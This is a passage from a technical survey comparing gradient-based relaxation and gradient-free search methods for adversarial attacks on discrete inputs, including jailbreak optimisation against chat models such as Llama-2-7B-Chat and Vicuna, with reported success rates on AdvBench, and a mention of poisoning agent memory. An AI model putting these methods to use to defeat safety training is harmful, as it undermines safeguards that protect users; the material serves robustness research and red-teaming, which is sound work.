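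GBDA can replace tokens but can't insert or delete them. Its tokens can also change when the text is tokenised again, a problem unrelated to mixtures. For example, it might produce the tokens "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the model's tokeniser would split that word into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found that this affects only about 2% of tokens, and they counted successes after converting the tokens to text and tokenising it again.

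### Tightening the relaxation as the loss falls

Mixtures give the optimiser room to move, but a solution made of mixtures is hard to turn back into tokens. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, therefore allow dense mixtures at first and restrict them as the attack gets closer to its target. Their attack, ADC, limits each position to about S tokens with nonzero weight, where

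S = exp(number of target tokens the model still gets wrong).

With 11 wrong tokens, S is about 60,000, which is larger than a vocabulary of 32,000 and so imposes no limit. With three wrong, S is about 20, and with none wrong it is 1, which forces every position to be one-hot. When S isn't a whole number, ADC rounds it up at some positions and down at the others. For example, one wrong token gives S ≈ 2.72, so 14 of 20 positions keep three tokens and 6 keep two.

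ADC also avoids the softmax that GBDA uses to keep its weights positive. Hu and colleagues point out that with softmax, the gradient on a token's score is proportional to that token's current weight. Once a token's weight is close to zero, the weight barely changes, even if the token would now be useful. Projection onto the simplex avoids this problem because a zero weight can grow again in the next step. This may partly explain why Geisler and colleagues did much better with projection than with GBDA.

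The sparsity schedule matters a great deal. Hu and colleagues tested it on 520 requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that safety training should lead a model to refuse:

| Limit on tokens per position | Success on Vicuna-7B | Success on Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
| Always 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| Always 3 | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive | 99.8% | 96.2% |

The attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat always failed when it could use three tokens per position throughout, and limiting it to a single token throughout restricted it too much.

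They also compared ADC with GCG at similar compute. An ADC step takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which they count as three forward passes. With 16 starting points and up to 5,000 steps, a full run costs 240,000 passes, or 93% of a GCG run. A hybrid, ADC+, uses eight starting points and then runs 100 GCG steps from the best string, at 67% of the cost of GCG. On the harder task of making a model output an exact string, the success rates were:

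| Model | GCG | ADC | ADC+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 41.3% | 32.6% | 75.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 90.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 52.4% | 92.9% | 98.4% |

ADC performed worse than GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but ADC+ outperformed both on every model. Hu and colleagues noticed that ADC slows down once the loss is low, probably because its large, fixed step size is too coarse for the final adjustments. These results support using relaxation to find a promising region and direct search for the last steps.

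### Where the rounding gap comes from

The *rounding gap*, the attack quality lost in turning a relaxed solution back into a valid input, can be very large. When Wang and colleagues allowed any embedding vectors, their attack succeeded every time, producing translations of more than 500 tokens. It succeeded far less often with real tokens, and they conclude that the discrete token space is the bottleneck.

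*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports a similar failure. The attack optimises an artificial embedding that keeps a reasoning model generating text up to a limit of 4,000 tokens. The nearest sequences of real tokens don't have this effect, because they are too far from the artificial embedding for the attack to work. Optimising the embedding to withstand random noise didn't solve the problem.

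It might seem that some loss is inevitable whenever an attacker rounds a mixture. But if the weights are probabilities and the attacker maximises the true average loss, rounding need not lose anything. The average loss over independent draws is

E(π) = Σ_x L(x) · π₁(x₁) · π₂(x₂) · … · π_n(x_n).

Every term in E contains exactly one probability from each position, so E is linear in the probabilities at position i when the other positions stay fixed. This makes E a weighted average of the expected losses from fixing position i at each of its values, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. The attacker can therefore fix position i at the value with the highest expected loss without lowering E, then do the same at the next position. After n steps, every position holds a single value, and the loss is at least as high as the initial value of E.

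For example, with all four features of the toy model at 0.5 and no change budget, the expected value of F, the model's true gain, is 0.825. Fixing *a* at 1 raises it to 1.075, fixing *b* at 1 raises it to 1.6, and fixing *c* at 1 raises it to 2.5. The choice for *d* makes no difference.

Karalias and Loukas (2020), in *Erdős Goes Neural*, use this procedure, called the method of conditional expectation, to turn a neural network's probabilities into solutions to graph problems. The procedure implies that when the constraints on each position are independent, the highest possible expected loss equals the highest loss of any valid input. The relaxation gives the attacker a smoother objective but doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case, since maximising the expected loss exactly would also solve the original NP-hard problem.

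Attacks still have a rounding gap because they run the network once on the averaged embeddings instead of computing this average. For some functions the two are the same. *Congruence Decomposition with Neural Block Solvers for Large-Scale PCI Assignment* (2026), which assigns identifiers to mobile-phone cells, has an objective built only from products of pairs of different positions, so its value at a mixture equals the average over random draws. F also has this property, but a neural network generally doesn't, because the loss at an average of two embeddings can be quite different from the average of the two losses.

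Feature *d* alone shows this. Turning it on or off has no effect on the gain, so the expected gain is 0 at every probability. But the network computes G, which adds 0.9d(1 − d). Gradient ascent raises *d* until this term peaks at *d* = 0.5, where the relaxed gain is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225. A real input can only have *d* = 0 or *d* = 1, and the gain is 0 at both, so no rounding method can preserve any of it.

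Mixtures can also cause gradient ascent to miss a useful change. The gradient at *a* = 0 is misleading, so gradient ascent leaves *a* off, but if *a* starts above 1/12, the gradient is positive and gradient ascent turns *a* on.

Gumbel-softmax reduces this error because its samples lie closer to valid inputs. If *d* has a probability of 0.5, the false gain averages 0.15 at a temperature of 1 and about 0.02 at a temperature of 0.1. It stays above zero at any positive temperature, and lower temperatures make the gradients noisier. Lowering the temperature also doesn't concentrate the attacker's probabilities on fewer tokens. Geisler and colleagues note that each sample can be almost one-hot while the distribution it comes from is still spread over many tokens.

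To avoid the gap by computing the true average, an attacker would have to run a neural network on every combination of values. They could estimate the average from random draws, but each step of the rounding procedure would then need enough draws to compare all the candidates at that position. *MEMSAD* (2026), which studies how attackers hide poisoned entries in an AI agent's memory, also finds that the difficulty lies in the discrete problem. Within a region where the network behaves linearly, its continuous problem can be solved in polynomial time, while the version with real tokens is NP-hard.

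### A shared change budget

The argument for lossless rounding assumes that the attacker can fix each position separately. A change budget links the positions, because changing one leaves fewer changes for the others. The natural relaxation limits the average number of changes, so some draws can exceed the budget.

Suppose the attacker in the toy model may change only one feature. Setting *b* and *c* to 0.5 each makes one change on average, and the expected gain is 0.575. No single change gains more than 0.5, so every valid rounding loses some of the expected gain. The relaxed solution looks better because a quarter of the draws turn on both features, which gains 2.0 but breaks the one-change budget.

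This can't happen if changes have diminishing returns, so that each one helps less when the attacker has already made others. Such functions are called *submodular*, and pipage rounding works for them. *Extending the Extension* (2024) explains that this method raises one fractional entry while lowering another until one of them is a whole number or a constraint stops it. *Submodular Functions* (2009), a survey, shows that at least one direction never lowers the expected value, because the value follows a convex curve as probability moves from one change to the other, and such a curve is highest at one of its ends. A random version described in *A Sharp Barrier of Consistent Submodular Maximization* (2026) never exceeds the limit and loses nothing on average, without needing to evaluate the function.

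In the toy model, *b* and *c* do the opposite, since each makes the other more valuable. Neural networks can have both kinds of interaction, so an attacker can't count on pipage rounding to preserve the loss. Karalias and Loukas point out that when they enforce a budget only on average, their one-at-a-time rounding can guarantee a good objective or a satisfied constraint, but not both. Xu, He and colleagues (2022) instead limit the probability of exceeding the budget in their attack on categorical data.

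### Rounding many positions at once

In practice, most relaxed attacks pick the largest weight at every position at once. The main objection is that the positions interact, so choices that each look reasonable can fail together. If *b* and *c* each have a probability of 0.45, rounding both turns them off, and the gain is 0. If they are rounded one at a time instead, turning on *b* while *c* is still at 0.45 has an expected gain of 1.01, and then turning on *c* brings the gain to 2.0.

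Gaiński and Bałazy (2023), in *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far*, measured how much this matters for text classifiers. Their attack, MANGO, optimises the weights, fixes one position, and then optimises the remaining positions again to make up for the damage. It starts with the position whose weights are most spread out, while there are still many others left to compensate. To choose a token there, it makes a shortlist from the weights and the gradient, then tests each candidate on the model. They compared it with GBDA and with a version that rounds everything at once. These are BERT's remaining accuracies, with the average number of queries:

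| Data set | All at once | GBDA | MANGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 43.7%, 102 queries | 12.9%, 1,098 | 2.7%, 496 |
| IMDB | 30.5%, 100 queries | 6.3%, 1,082 | 0.3%, 1,647 |
| Yelp | 35.1%, 102 queries | 4.5%, 1,101 | 8.5%, 1,128 |

The version that rounds all at once also used far fewer queries, so rounding may not fully explain why it did worse. The loss curves are more direct evidence of the harm from rounding. On a sample of nine film reviews, that version reached the lowest relaxed loss of the three, but its loss rose sharply when it rounded, and it ended up the worst. GBDA's relaxed loss was higher but rose much less, and MANGO ended with the lowest loss on real text.

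Defenders of relaxation also point to annealing, which gradually concentrates the weight at each position on one token so that rounding changes little. Lowering the Gumbel-softmax temperature does this, as does tightening ADC's limit. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) adds a penalty for the divergence between the weights and their rounded version. At each position, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the largest weight, which is 0.69 when that weight is 0.5 and 0.01 when it is 0.99. But if the penalty becomes strong too early, it can lock in tokens before the optimiser has compared many alternatives.

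Another reply is to round many times by random sampling and keep the best result. If the draws are independent and each has a 5% chance of fooling the model, 100 draws have a 99.4% chance of at least one success. In *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models*, Sadrizadeh, Barbier and colleagues (2023) use Gumbel-softmax to optimise a distribution over sentences, then draw 100 sentences from it and keep the one that does the most damage to the translation. An attack counts as a success if it cuts the translation's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, by more than half. On English-to-French translation with the Marian model, their attack succeeded on 71.8% of sentences, compared with 36.2% and 28.1% for two earlier attacks. Optimising the distribution took 2.9 seconds per sentence, and drawing and checking the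 100 samples took another 4.8 seconds.

Attackers can also check valid inputs throughout the run instead of waiting until the end. PGD on the simplex and ADC both round their weights at every step and run the model on the result, and *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) does something similar with PEZ, returning the best prompt from 3,000 steps. This takes one extra forward pass per step for PGD and ADC, and a bad final rounding can no longer ruin the attack. But Geisler and colleagues found that PGD sometimes goes many steps without finding a better string, even while gradients of the relaxed loss keep changing the weights.

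## The case for search by model evaluations alone

Relaxed attacks have a rounding gap because they optimise inputs that nobody can submit to the model. An attacker can avoid this gap by searching with model evaluations alone and testing real inputs throughout. Every score is then exact, and nothing needs rounding at the end.

Search by model evaluations alone works on models that have no gradients, such as decision trees, and on models whose weights the attacker can't see. But it needs a score that shows whether a change helped. For example, *AdvCat* (Orsini, Bao and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the attacked system returns its confidence along with its label, and leaves the label-only case for later work.

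### Constraints as filters

The attacker can impose any rule that a program can check, by discarding candidates that break it before querying the model. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library for attacks on text classifiers, includes one attack with six such rules. At most 20% of the words may change, and no word may change twice. Each new word must have an embedding close to that of the old word, and a language model must rank it among the four best fits for its position. Very common words may not change, and if the task compares two sentences, only the second may change. The attacker can enforce all these rules without a gradient, whereas GBDA had to turn its requirements into differentiable penalties.

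A search that uses only model evaluations can make any kind of change to the input. Lei and colleagues' attack, for example, can replace whole sentences with paraphrases. A paraphrase often has a different number of words, so the gradient at the original sentence may correspond to the wrong positions in the new one. They therefore choose paraphrases by the model's output alone.

Search can handle costs as easily as rules. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) treats an attack as a search through a graph of valid inputs, where each allowed change has its own cost. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, can then find the adversarial example with the lowest total cost. To do this efficiently, however, the search uses a measure of the model's robustness in continuous space, which requires white-box access.

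### Greedy search and beam search

Greedy search tests every allowed swap, makes the best one, and repeats until the label changes or no allowed swaps remain. If each of W words has T substitutes and may change only once, a run takes up to W steps of up to W × T queries each, so the number of queries grows as W²T. A full run on 20 words with 10 substitutes each takes 200 + 190 + … + 10 = 2,100 queries. Beam search does the same from the b best inputs at each step, so its queries grow as bW²T.

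In the toy model, this search turns on *a*, then *b*, and gets stuck at a gain of 0.7. It takes seven evaluations, four for the first change and three for the second. All seven measurements are correct, but the search still gets stuck because the best single change isn't part of the best pair.

A beam of width two keeps both *a* and *b* after the first four evaluations. From *a* it tests *ab*, *ac* and *ad*. From *b* it tests only *bc* and *bd*, because it has already tested *ab*. The pair *bc* gains 2.0, so beam search finds the best attack with nine distinct evaluations. Exhaustive search needs ten because it also tests *cd*.

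Saving one evaluation hardly matters, but the gap widens quickly as features are added. With n on/off features and a budget of two, this beam search takes 3n − 3 evaluations, while the number of pairs grows with the square of n. A larger budget widens the gap further:

| Features | Change budget | Greedy | Beam of width 2 | Exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 2 | 199 | 297 | 5,050 |
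| 100 | 5 | 490 | at most 880 | about 79 million |

More features also make a narrow beam more likely to miss the best combination. If *d* added 0.3 on its own, a beam of width two would keep *a* and *d*, drop *b*, and finish at 0.8 without testing *bc*.

Orsini and colleagues use a version of greedy search that can take back earlier choices. It tests each new feature together with every subset of the features it has already chosen. In the toy model, it still chooses *a* and then *b*, but next it tests *c* with *b* alone and finds the best pair. However, the number of subsets doubles at every step, so five steps on the 20-word text can take 5,220 queries, compared with 900 for plain greedy search.

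They also offer two searches that use fewer queries. One tests only a random sample of the features at each step. The other treats the choice of feature as a multi-armed bandit problem. It changes every feature once, then repeatedly picks the one with the highest average reward plus a bonus for features it has rarely tried. After the initial tests, each step takes a single query.

### Ranking the words first

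Greedy search can save most of its queries by deciding in advance which words to attack. It first measures how much the score changes when it deletes each word or replaces it with an "unknown" token, which takes W queries. It then goes through the words in order of importance, tests all the substitutes for each, and keeps the best. This takes W + WT queries in total, or 220 for the 20-word text, so the number of queries grows only as WT.

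The Greedy Attack in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, which also picks the positions separately, reduced a character-based classifier to random guessing by changing five characters.

An important word may have no allowed substitute that helps the attack. One variant therefore multiplies each word's importance score by the best gain from any of its substitutes, but it has to test every substitute before ranking the words. The ranking is also based on the original text, so it doesn't account for how one swap changes the value of the next. In the toy model, ranking the features by their separate effects puts *a* and *b* first, and the attack stops at 0.7 after five evaluations.

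### Genetic algorithms

Greedy search builds up one input at a time, while a genetic algorithm improves a whole population and combines its members. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, use a population of 60 altered sentences and up to 20 generations:

1. Make each sentence by replacing one random word in the original. To choose the replacement, take the word's eight nearest neighbours in a table of embeddings, discard any that are too far away, and keep the four that best fit the context according to a language model. Test these on the attacked model and use the one that gives the target label the highest probability.
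2. Stop if the best sentence in the population gets the target label.
3. Otherwise, copy the best sentence into the next generation.
4. Fill the other 59 places with children. Pick two parents for each, favouring high scores, and take each word from one parent or the other with equal probability.
5. Replace one random word in each child as in step 1, then return to step 2.

With p sentences and g generations, the number of queries grows as gpT. Here it is about 20 × 60 × 4 = 4,800, regardless of the text's length.

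Combining parents can bring together changes that look weak separately. If one parent in the toy model has only *b* on and the other only *c*, their child inherits both with probability 1/4. The algorithm seldom picks such parents, though, because both have low scores.

Alzantot and colleagues report a 97% success rate for their genetic algorithm on film reviews, against 52% for a baseline that repeats the random replacement in step 1 without a population. That baseline doesn't compare different words before changing one, so it is weaker than proper greedy search. Yoo and colleagues later found that the genetic algorithm was generally worse than beam search.

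They also found that combining two acceptable sentences could produce an unacceptable child, which the original code didn't check for. Their version checks every child, retries up to 20 times if the check fails, and then falls back on one of the parents.

### Particle swarms

Particle swarm optimisation was designed for continuous spaces, where a group of points moves towards the best positions found so far. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to text. Each of the 60 particles is a sentence, which starts as the original with one random word replaced. The algorithm records the best sentence found by each particle and by the whole group.

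Each particle also has a velocity v for every word, which controls how likely that word is to change. At each iteration the velocity becomes

ωv + (1 − ω)(I₁ + I₂).

I₁ is 1 if the current word matches the word at that position in the particle's own best sentence and −1 otherwise, and I₂ is the same for the swarm's best sentence. The particle may then move towards its own best sentence, and then towards the swarm's best. In each move, it copies each word from that best sentence with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v)).

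For example, suppose v is 0, ω is 0.5 and the current word matches neither best sentence. The new velocity is −1, so each move has a 27% chance of copying the word. Oddly, a mismatch makes copying less likely, so sentences change only gradually.

Over 20 iterations, a particle's probability of moving towards its own best sentence falls from 0.8 to 0.2, while its probability of moving towards the swarm's best rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The search therefore spreads out early and gathers around the best sentence later. After each move the algorithm may also replace a random word. The probability of this falls as the sentence gets further from the original, reaching 50% when a quarter of the words have changed and zero when half have.

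In the version Yoo and colleagues tested, the algorithm generates every possible single swap for a particle before sampling one. They give its query order as gpWT, so it needs by far the most queries of these methods.

### Random local search

The simplest method visits the words in random order, tries one random substitute for each, and keeps it if the score improves. One pass over W words takes at most W queries. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) uses this as a baseline, along with a version that makes several passes.

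In the toy model, one pass turns on the first two of *a*, *b* and *c* that it reaches, so it finds *bc* one time in three. Restarting after each failure takes 7.5 evaluations on average, including repeats, which is fewer than beam search needs. But restarting works only because there are so few pairs. If 100 features each helped a little, a pass with a budget of two would find any particular pair once in 4,950 attempts.

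The orders below, which apart from the one for random search come from Yoo and colleagues, show how differently the costs grow:

| Search | Query order | Value for 20 words, 10 substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Random local search, one pass | W | 20 |
| Greedy with importance ranking | WT | 200 |
| Greedy | W²T | 4,000 |
| Genetic, 60 sentences, 20 generations | gpT | 12,000 |
| Beam of width 8 | bW²T | 32,000 |
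| Particle swarm, 60 particles, 20 iterations | gpWT | 240,000 |

Actual counts are usually lower, because a search stops when it succeeds and has fewer words left to change at each step.

### A guarantee for greedy search

Greedy search can fail badly, but under one condition it can't end up far from the best attack. Let f(S) be the largest gain the attacker can get by changing only positions in the set S. This can't fall as S grows, because the attacker can always leave a position alone. The condition is submodularity, the same diminishing returns that pipage rounding relies on. For any set X contained in a larger set Y, and any position i outside Y,

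f(X ∪ {i}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {i}) − f(Y).

*Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) credits papers from 1978 with the proof that greedy search then reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011) gives the main steps. Suppose the best attack changes m positions, and greedy search still falls short of its gain. Adding all m positions would close the gap. With diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least the whole gap, so one of them must close at least 1/m of it. Greedy search picks the best position available, so each step closes at least 1/m of the remaining gap. After m steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/m)^m of the best gain, which is 25% for two changes, 33% for five, and never more than 1/e, about 37%.

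This guarantee applies to the gain, but an attack succeeds only if the label changes. If the label changes once the gain reaches 1, greedy search is certain to succeed only when the best attack gains at least 1.58.

Computing f(S) also requires finding the best combination of substitutes for all the positions in S. With five words and ten substitutes each, there are 11^5 = 161,051 combinations, counting the option of leaving each word unchanged. Ordinary greedy search fixes each substitute as it goes, so it chooses pairs of a position and a value, with at most one pair per position. For constraints of this type, *Submodular Maximization Under A Matroid Constraint* (2018) gives a general guarantee of only 1/2 of the optimal value, though it adds that greedy search does far better in practice and is sometimes close to optimal.

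### Which classifiers meet the condition

Lei and colleagues proved that the condition holds for simplified versions of two kinds of text classifier. One is a convolutional network, which applies a set of filters to short windows of words, takes each filter's highest response in the text, and computes a weighted sum of these maximums. Taking a maximum produces diminishing returns. If a filter's highest response is 3, a swap that produces a response of 5 raises the maximum by 2, but only by 1 if another swap has already raised it to 4.

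The theorem assumes that the windows don't overlap, that no output weight is negative, and that the attacker uses only swaps that don't lower any filter's response. It also leaves out the softmax layer and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

Even these assumptions aren't quite enough if a window holds several words. The proof handles longer windows by treating each one as a single unit, but an attacker who swaps individual words can get increasing returns. Suppose a filter's highest response is 3, and swapping either of two words in another window raises that window's response from 0 to 2. Neither swap alone changes the maximum, but together they raise it to 4.

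The other classifier is a recurrent network, which reads the text one word at a time and updates a hidden state. For this network, the theorem requires the hidden state to be a single number, the state and output weights to be positive, and the activation function to be non-decreasing and concave, so that equal increases in its input add less and less to its output. The common ReLU function isn't concave, and the sigmoid and tanh functions are concave only for positive inputs.

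The models in their experiments don't satisfy these conditions. Their convolutional network used windows of three words and kept dropout on during the attack, and their recurrent network, an LSTM, had 512 hidden units. They compared three ways of choosing word swaps on the convolutional network, with up to 20% of the words open to change:

| How the attack chooses swaps | Fake news | Spam | Yelp reviews |
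|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | 12.8% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| Greedy search by model evaluations | 28.4% | 24.9% | 45.0% |
| Gradient picks words, evaluations pick substitutes | 45.4% | 45.3% | 55.9% |

Evaluations alone clearly beat the gradient alone, but combining the two worked best and took only about a quarter as long as greedy search. The combined method picks the five words with the largest gradients and tests combinations of their substitutes, so it can find swaps that work well together. Dropout may have exaggerated this method's advantage, since Lei and colleagues point out that its randomness makes the effect of a single swap hard to detect, while five swaps at once have a clearer effect.

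### Changes that work only together

The toy model breaks the condition because of the term 1.7*bc*, which makes *c* worth more once *b* is on.

A weaker guarantee still applies. *Submodular meets Spectral* (2011) measures how close a function is to being submodular with a number γ, the submodularity ratio. In *EXACT* (2026), the separate gains from any group of additions to any starting set must add up to at least γ times the joint gain. Greedy search then reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value. In the toy model, *b* and *c* gain 0.3 separately and 2.0 together, so γ is 0.15 and greedy search is guaranteed about 14% of the best gain, or 0.28. It actually gets 0.7, or 35%.

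Beam search happens to find the best pair here, but *On Maximizing a Weakly Submodular Function over a Matroid Constraint* (2026) reports a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on greedy search's guarantee for functions of this kind.

Trained networks generally have weights of both signs, and Orsini and colleagues call the assumption of non-negative weights unrealistic. They prove a guarantee based on γ for any sufficiently smooth classifier. The theorem only bounds how far their method can fall short of the optimum, although they describe the method as "provably optimal". The bound on γ can approach zero when the classifier's output curves sharply compared with its gradient, so smoothness alone doesn't ensure a useful guarantee.

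There is some indirect evidence that real networks are better behaved than this worst case. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers, the networks behind modern language models, may be approximately submodular. In their tests, greedy search often did nearly as well as wider searches, as we would expect if few changes depended on each other. But this would also happen if the constraints left so few candidates that every method tried nearly all of them.

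### How many candidates remain

Defenders of searching without gradients argue that constraints often leave few swaps to test. They are answering the objection that such a search wastes queries on swaps a backward pass could have ruled out. Zang and colleagues found that two common methods gave averages of 3 to 4 substitutes per word on three datasets. Their own method, which matches words that share basic units of meaning in a dictionary, gave 11 to 14. At 11 substitutes per word, a 17-word sentence has only 187 single swaps.

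Stricter rules leave few substitutes to search. Berger and colleagues examined a benchmark that requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the embeddings of the original word and its substitute. The average word had 0.72 permitted substitutes, and words with at least one had 2.63 on average. Further rules on grammar and meaning removed some of these. With so few substitutes, an attacker can try them all, and using gradients would save little work.

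But the rules that reduce the computation needed for search also make the attack weaker. On film reviews, greedy search succeeded on 20.6% of texts under the strict rules and on all texts without them. Random local search with repeated passes came close, at 17.3% and 98.7%. Berger and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks can't show which search method is better, because the strict rules leave too little to search and the models are too easy to fool without them.

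The reply also fails when the attacker may use any token, as in many attacks on language models. In the earlier example with 640,000 possible swaps, search by evaluations alone can test only a small random sample of them at each step, while GCG chooses which swaps to test from a shortlist.

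## How well gradients predict the effect of a swap

A gradient-guided attack needs a backward pass at every step to build its shortlist. This is worthwhile only if the flip estimate beats chance at ranking swaps by enough to make up for the extra candidates the attacker could have tested in the same time. There are good reasons to expect poor estimates, and on language models the measured rankings are barely better than random. Even so, attacks that use the gradient often outperform attacks that choose swaps at random.

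### Distance and direction

The flip estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way from the old embedding to the new one. In practice it changes along the way, so the error can build up with distance. Suppose that moving the embedding by one unit changes the gradient by at most K. After a distance t, the gradient has changed by at most Kt. Adding up these differences over a swap that moves the embedding a distance D gives

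|true change − flip estimate| ≤ KD²/2.

This is the standard bound on the error of a first-order Taylor approximation, and both *Oops I Took A Gradient* and Xu and colleagues build theoretical results on it. The estimate grows in proportion to D, while the possible error grows with D².

In the earlier example, replacing "lunch" with "food" moved the embedding by a squared distance of 0.2, and the estimated change in loss was 0.26. For "brunch", the squared distance was 1 and the estimate was −0.58. If K is 2, the errors in these estimates are at most 0.2 and 1. "Food" is then certain to raise the loss, by between 0.06 and 0.46, but the effect of "brunch" could be anywhere from a decrease of 1.58 to an increase of 0.42. With an image, the attacker could reduce the error by taking a smaller step, but with text there may be no closer token.

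Distance also distorts the ranking. The size of the flip estimate is the length of the gradient times D times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the move, so a token can score well just by being far away. Suppose the gradient has length 1, K is 0.5 and the attacker wants to lower the loss. A token at a distance of 1, with a cosine of 0.9 to the downhill direction, has a predicted decrease of 0.9 and an error of at most 0.25. A token at a distance of 4, with a cosine of 0.3, has a predicted decrease of 1.2, so it ranks first, but the error could be as large as 4 and the swap could raise the loss by as much as 2.8.

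More generally, for a gradient of length ‖g‖ and a move with cosine c, the bound guarantees a decrease only when

D < 2c‖g‖/K.

If the gradient is small or changes quickly, there may be no token within this distance.

These are worst cases, and on smooth functions the estimate can be very good. The sampler in *Oops I Took A Gradient* uses flip estimates to propose changes. Its guarantee depends on the same quantity: per step, it is at least e^(−KD²/2) times as efficient as a sampler that computes every effect exactly. In the Ising model, a grid of on/off points in which neighbours influence each other, K is at most 0.8 at a connection strength of 0.1. The sampler therefore keeps at least 67% of the efficiency on a grid of any size, without evaluating the function once for every point. Even this bound is pessimistic, because no point is its own neighbour, so the function is linear in each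 point's state and the estimate for a single flip is exact.

### Saturated outputs

A very confident classifier has a small gradient, even if some swap would change its label. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability p of 0.999, and the attacker wants to raise the loss, −ln p. The derivative of this loss with respect to the label's score is −(1 − p), or −0.001. A swap that lowers the score by 10 would cut the probability to about 0.04 and raise the loss by 3.1, but the gradient estimate of that rise is only 0.01.

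If every swap acts through that one score, saturation shrinks all the estimates by the same factor and doesn't change their order. Saturation inside the network does more harm because it affects some swaps and not others. A ReLU unit outputs zero and passes back no gradient when its input is negative, so the flip estimate leaves out any effect a swap might have by switching the unit on.

Taking a maximum has a similar effect. In the earlier example of a convolutional filter, a swap in another window raised the highest response from 3 to 5. The gradient through that filter in that window is zero because a slight change there leaves the maximum at 3. This may be one reason Lei and colleagues' gradient-only attack on such a network did much worse than greedy search using model evaluations.

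### Swaps that interact

Knowing the exact effect of each swap doesn't tell an attacker the effect of several swaps together. In the toy model, the estimates for *b* and *c* are both exact, but making both swaps gains 1.7 more than the sum of the two estimates. An attack that makes several swaps from one gradient has this error in addition to the error in each estimate. Recomputing the gradient after every swap reveals the extra gain once *b* is on, but it doesn't give the attacker a reason to choose *b*.

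Gradients can mispredict the effect of changing a graph's edges. A graph neural network can classify the nodes in a graph, and an attacker tries to cause errors by flipping edges, which means adding or removing them. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) plot the loss as two edges change. In one case, the gradient predicts that a flip will lower the loss, but the flip raises it. In another, each of two flips lowers the loss on its own, but the two together raise it, and the paper reports that this happens for many edges. One cause, according to *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022), is that in a typical two-layer network, the state of one edge affects the gradient for another edge when both touch the same node.

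Gradient attacks can also fall short even when they estimate the effect of each flip perfectly, because they may be optimising the wrong loss. The attacker in *EvA* wants to lower accuracy, which isn't differentiable, so a gradient attack has to use a substitute loss. Akhondzadeh and colleagues point out that cross-entropy, the usual choice, can waste the change budget on nodes the model already gets wrong. Their genetic algorithm optimises accuracy directly, and it worked better that way than with either of the two substitute losses they tried.

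### Behaviour between valid inputs

The gradient also depends on how the network behaves at inputs that nobody can submit. In the toy model, F and G agree at every valid input, but their gradients with all four features off are very different:

| Feature | True effect of turning it on | Gradient of F | Gradient of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| *b* | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| *c* | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
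| *d* | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

An attacker who has F can rank single changes perfectly, while one who has G starts with the useless *d*. No test on valid inputs could distinguish the two networks, so a model can behave normally in use and still have a misleading gradient.

The errors are as large as the bound allows. As *d* goes from 0 to 1, its gradient in G falls from 0.9 to −0.9, and the error is 0.9, half of that change of 1.8. For *a*, the gradient rises from −0.1 to 1.1, and the error is 0.6, half of that change of 1.2.

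*Oops I Took A Gradient* notes that many continuous functions can match the same discrete one, and recommends using the one whose gradient changes most slowly. Someone writing a statistical model can follow this advice, but an attacker has to take the network as its developers trained it. In principle, the attacker could use the expected loss E from the section on relaxation for any network. E is linear in the probabilities at each position, so its gradient at a valid input gives the exact effect of every single swap. For a general network, though, computing that gradient means finding all those effects, which is the work the attacker hoped to avoid.

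A correction that takes less computation is to sample the gradient at several points between the old value and the new one. The average gradient along that path, times the distance, equals the true change. For *d*, the values between 0.9 and −0.9 average to zero, which is correct. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019) uses this method, called integrated gradients, to attack graph networks whose node features are 0 or 1. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* applies it to edges and reports a substantial reduction in error. Doing this for every edge would take too long, so the method first uses the ordinary gradient to pick a small group of candidates. The correction makes most sense when the attacker can't easily measure the effect of a change. If they can run the model on the altered input, one forward pass gives the exact change.

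### Measured rankings

Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Homotopy*, compared the gradient's ranking of token swaps with the ranking by actual loss on four chat models. They took 20 requests from AdvBench and picked four random positions in the attack string for each. At each position, they tried every token in the vocabulary and recorded the loss. This takes 2.56 million evaluations for a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and about 10.3 million for Llama-3, which has 128,256.

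They scored the agreement between the two orders with *rank-biased overlap*, a weighted average of the share of tokens that two lists have in common in their top 1, top 2, top 3 and so on. The top of the list usually gets more weight. A score of 1 means the orders are identical.

| Model | Gradient order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.517 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.506 | 0.50 |
| Mistral-v0.3 7B | 0.503 | 0.498 |
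| Vicuna-v1.5 7B | 0.507 | 0.50 |

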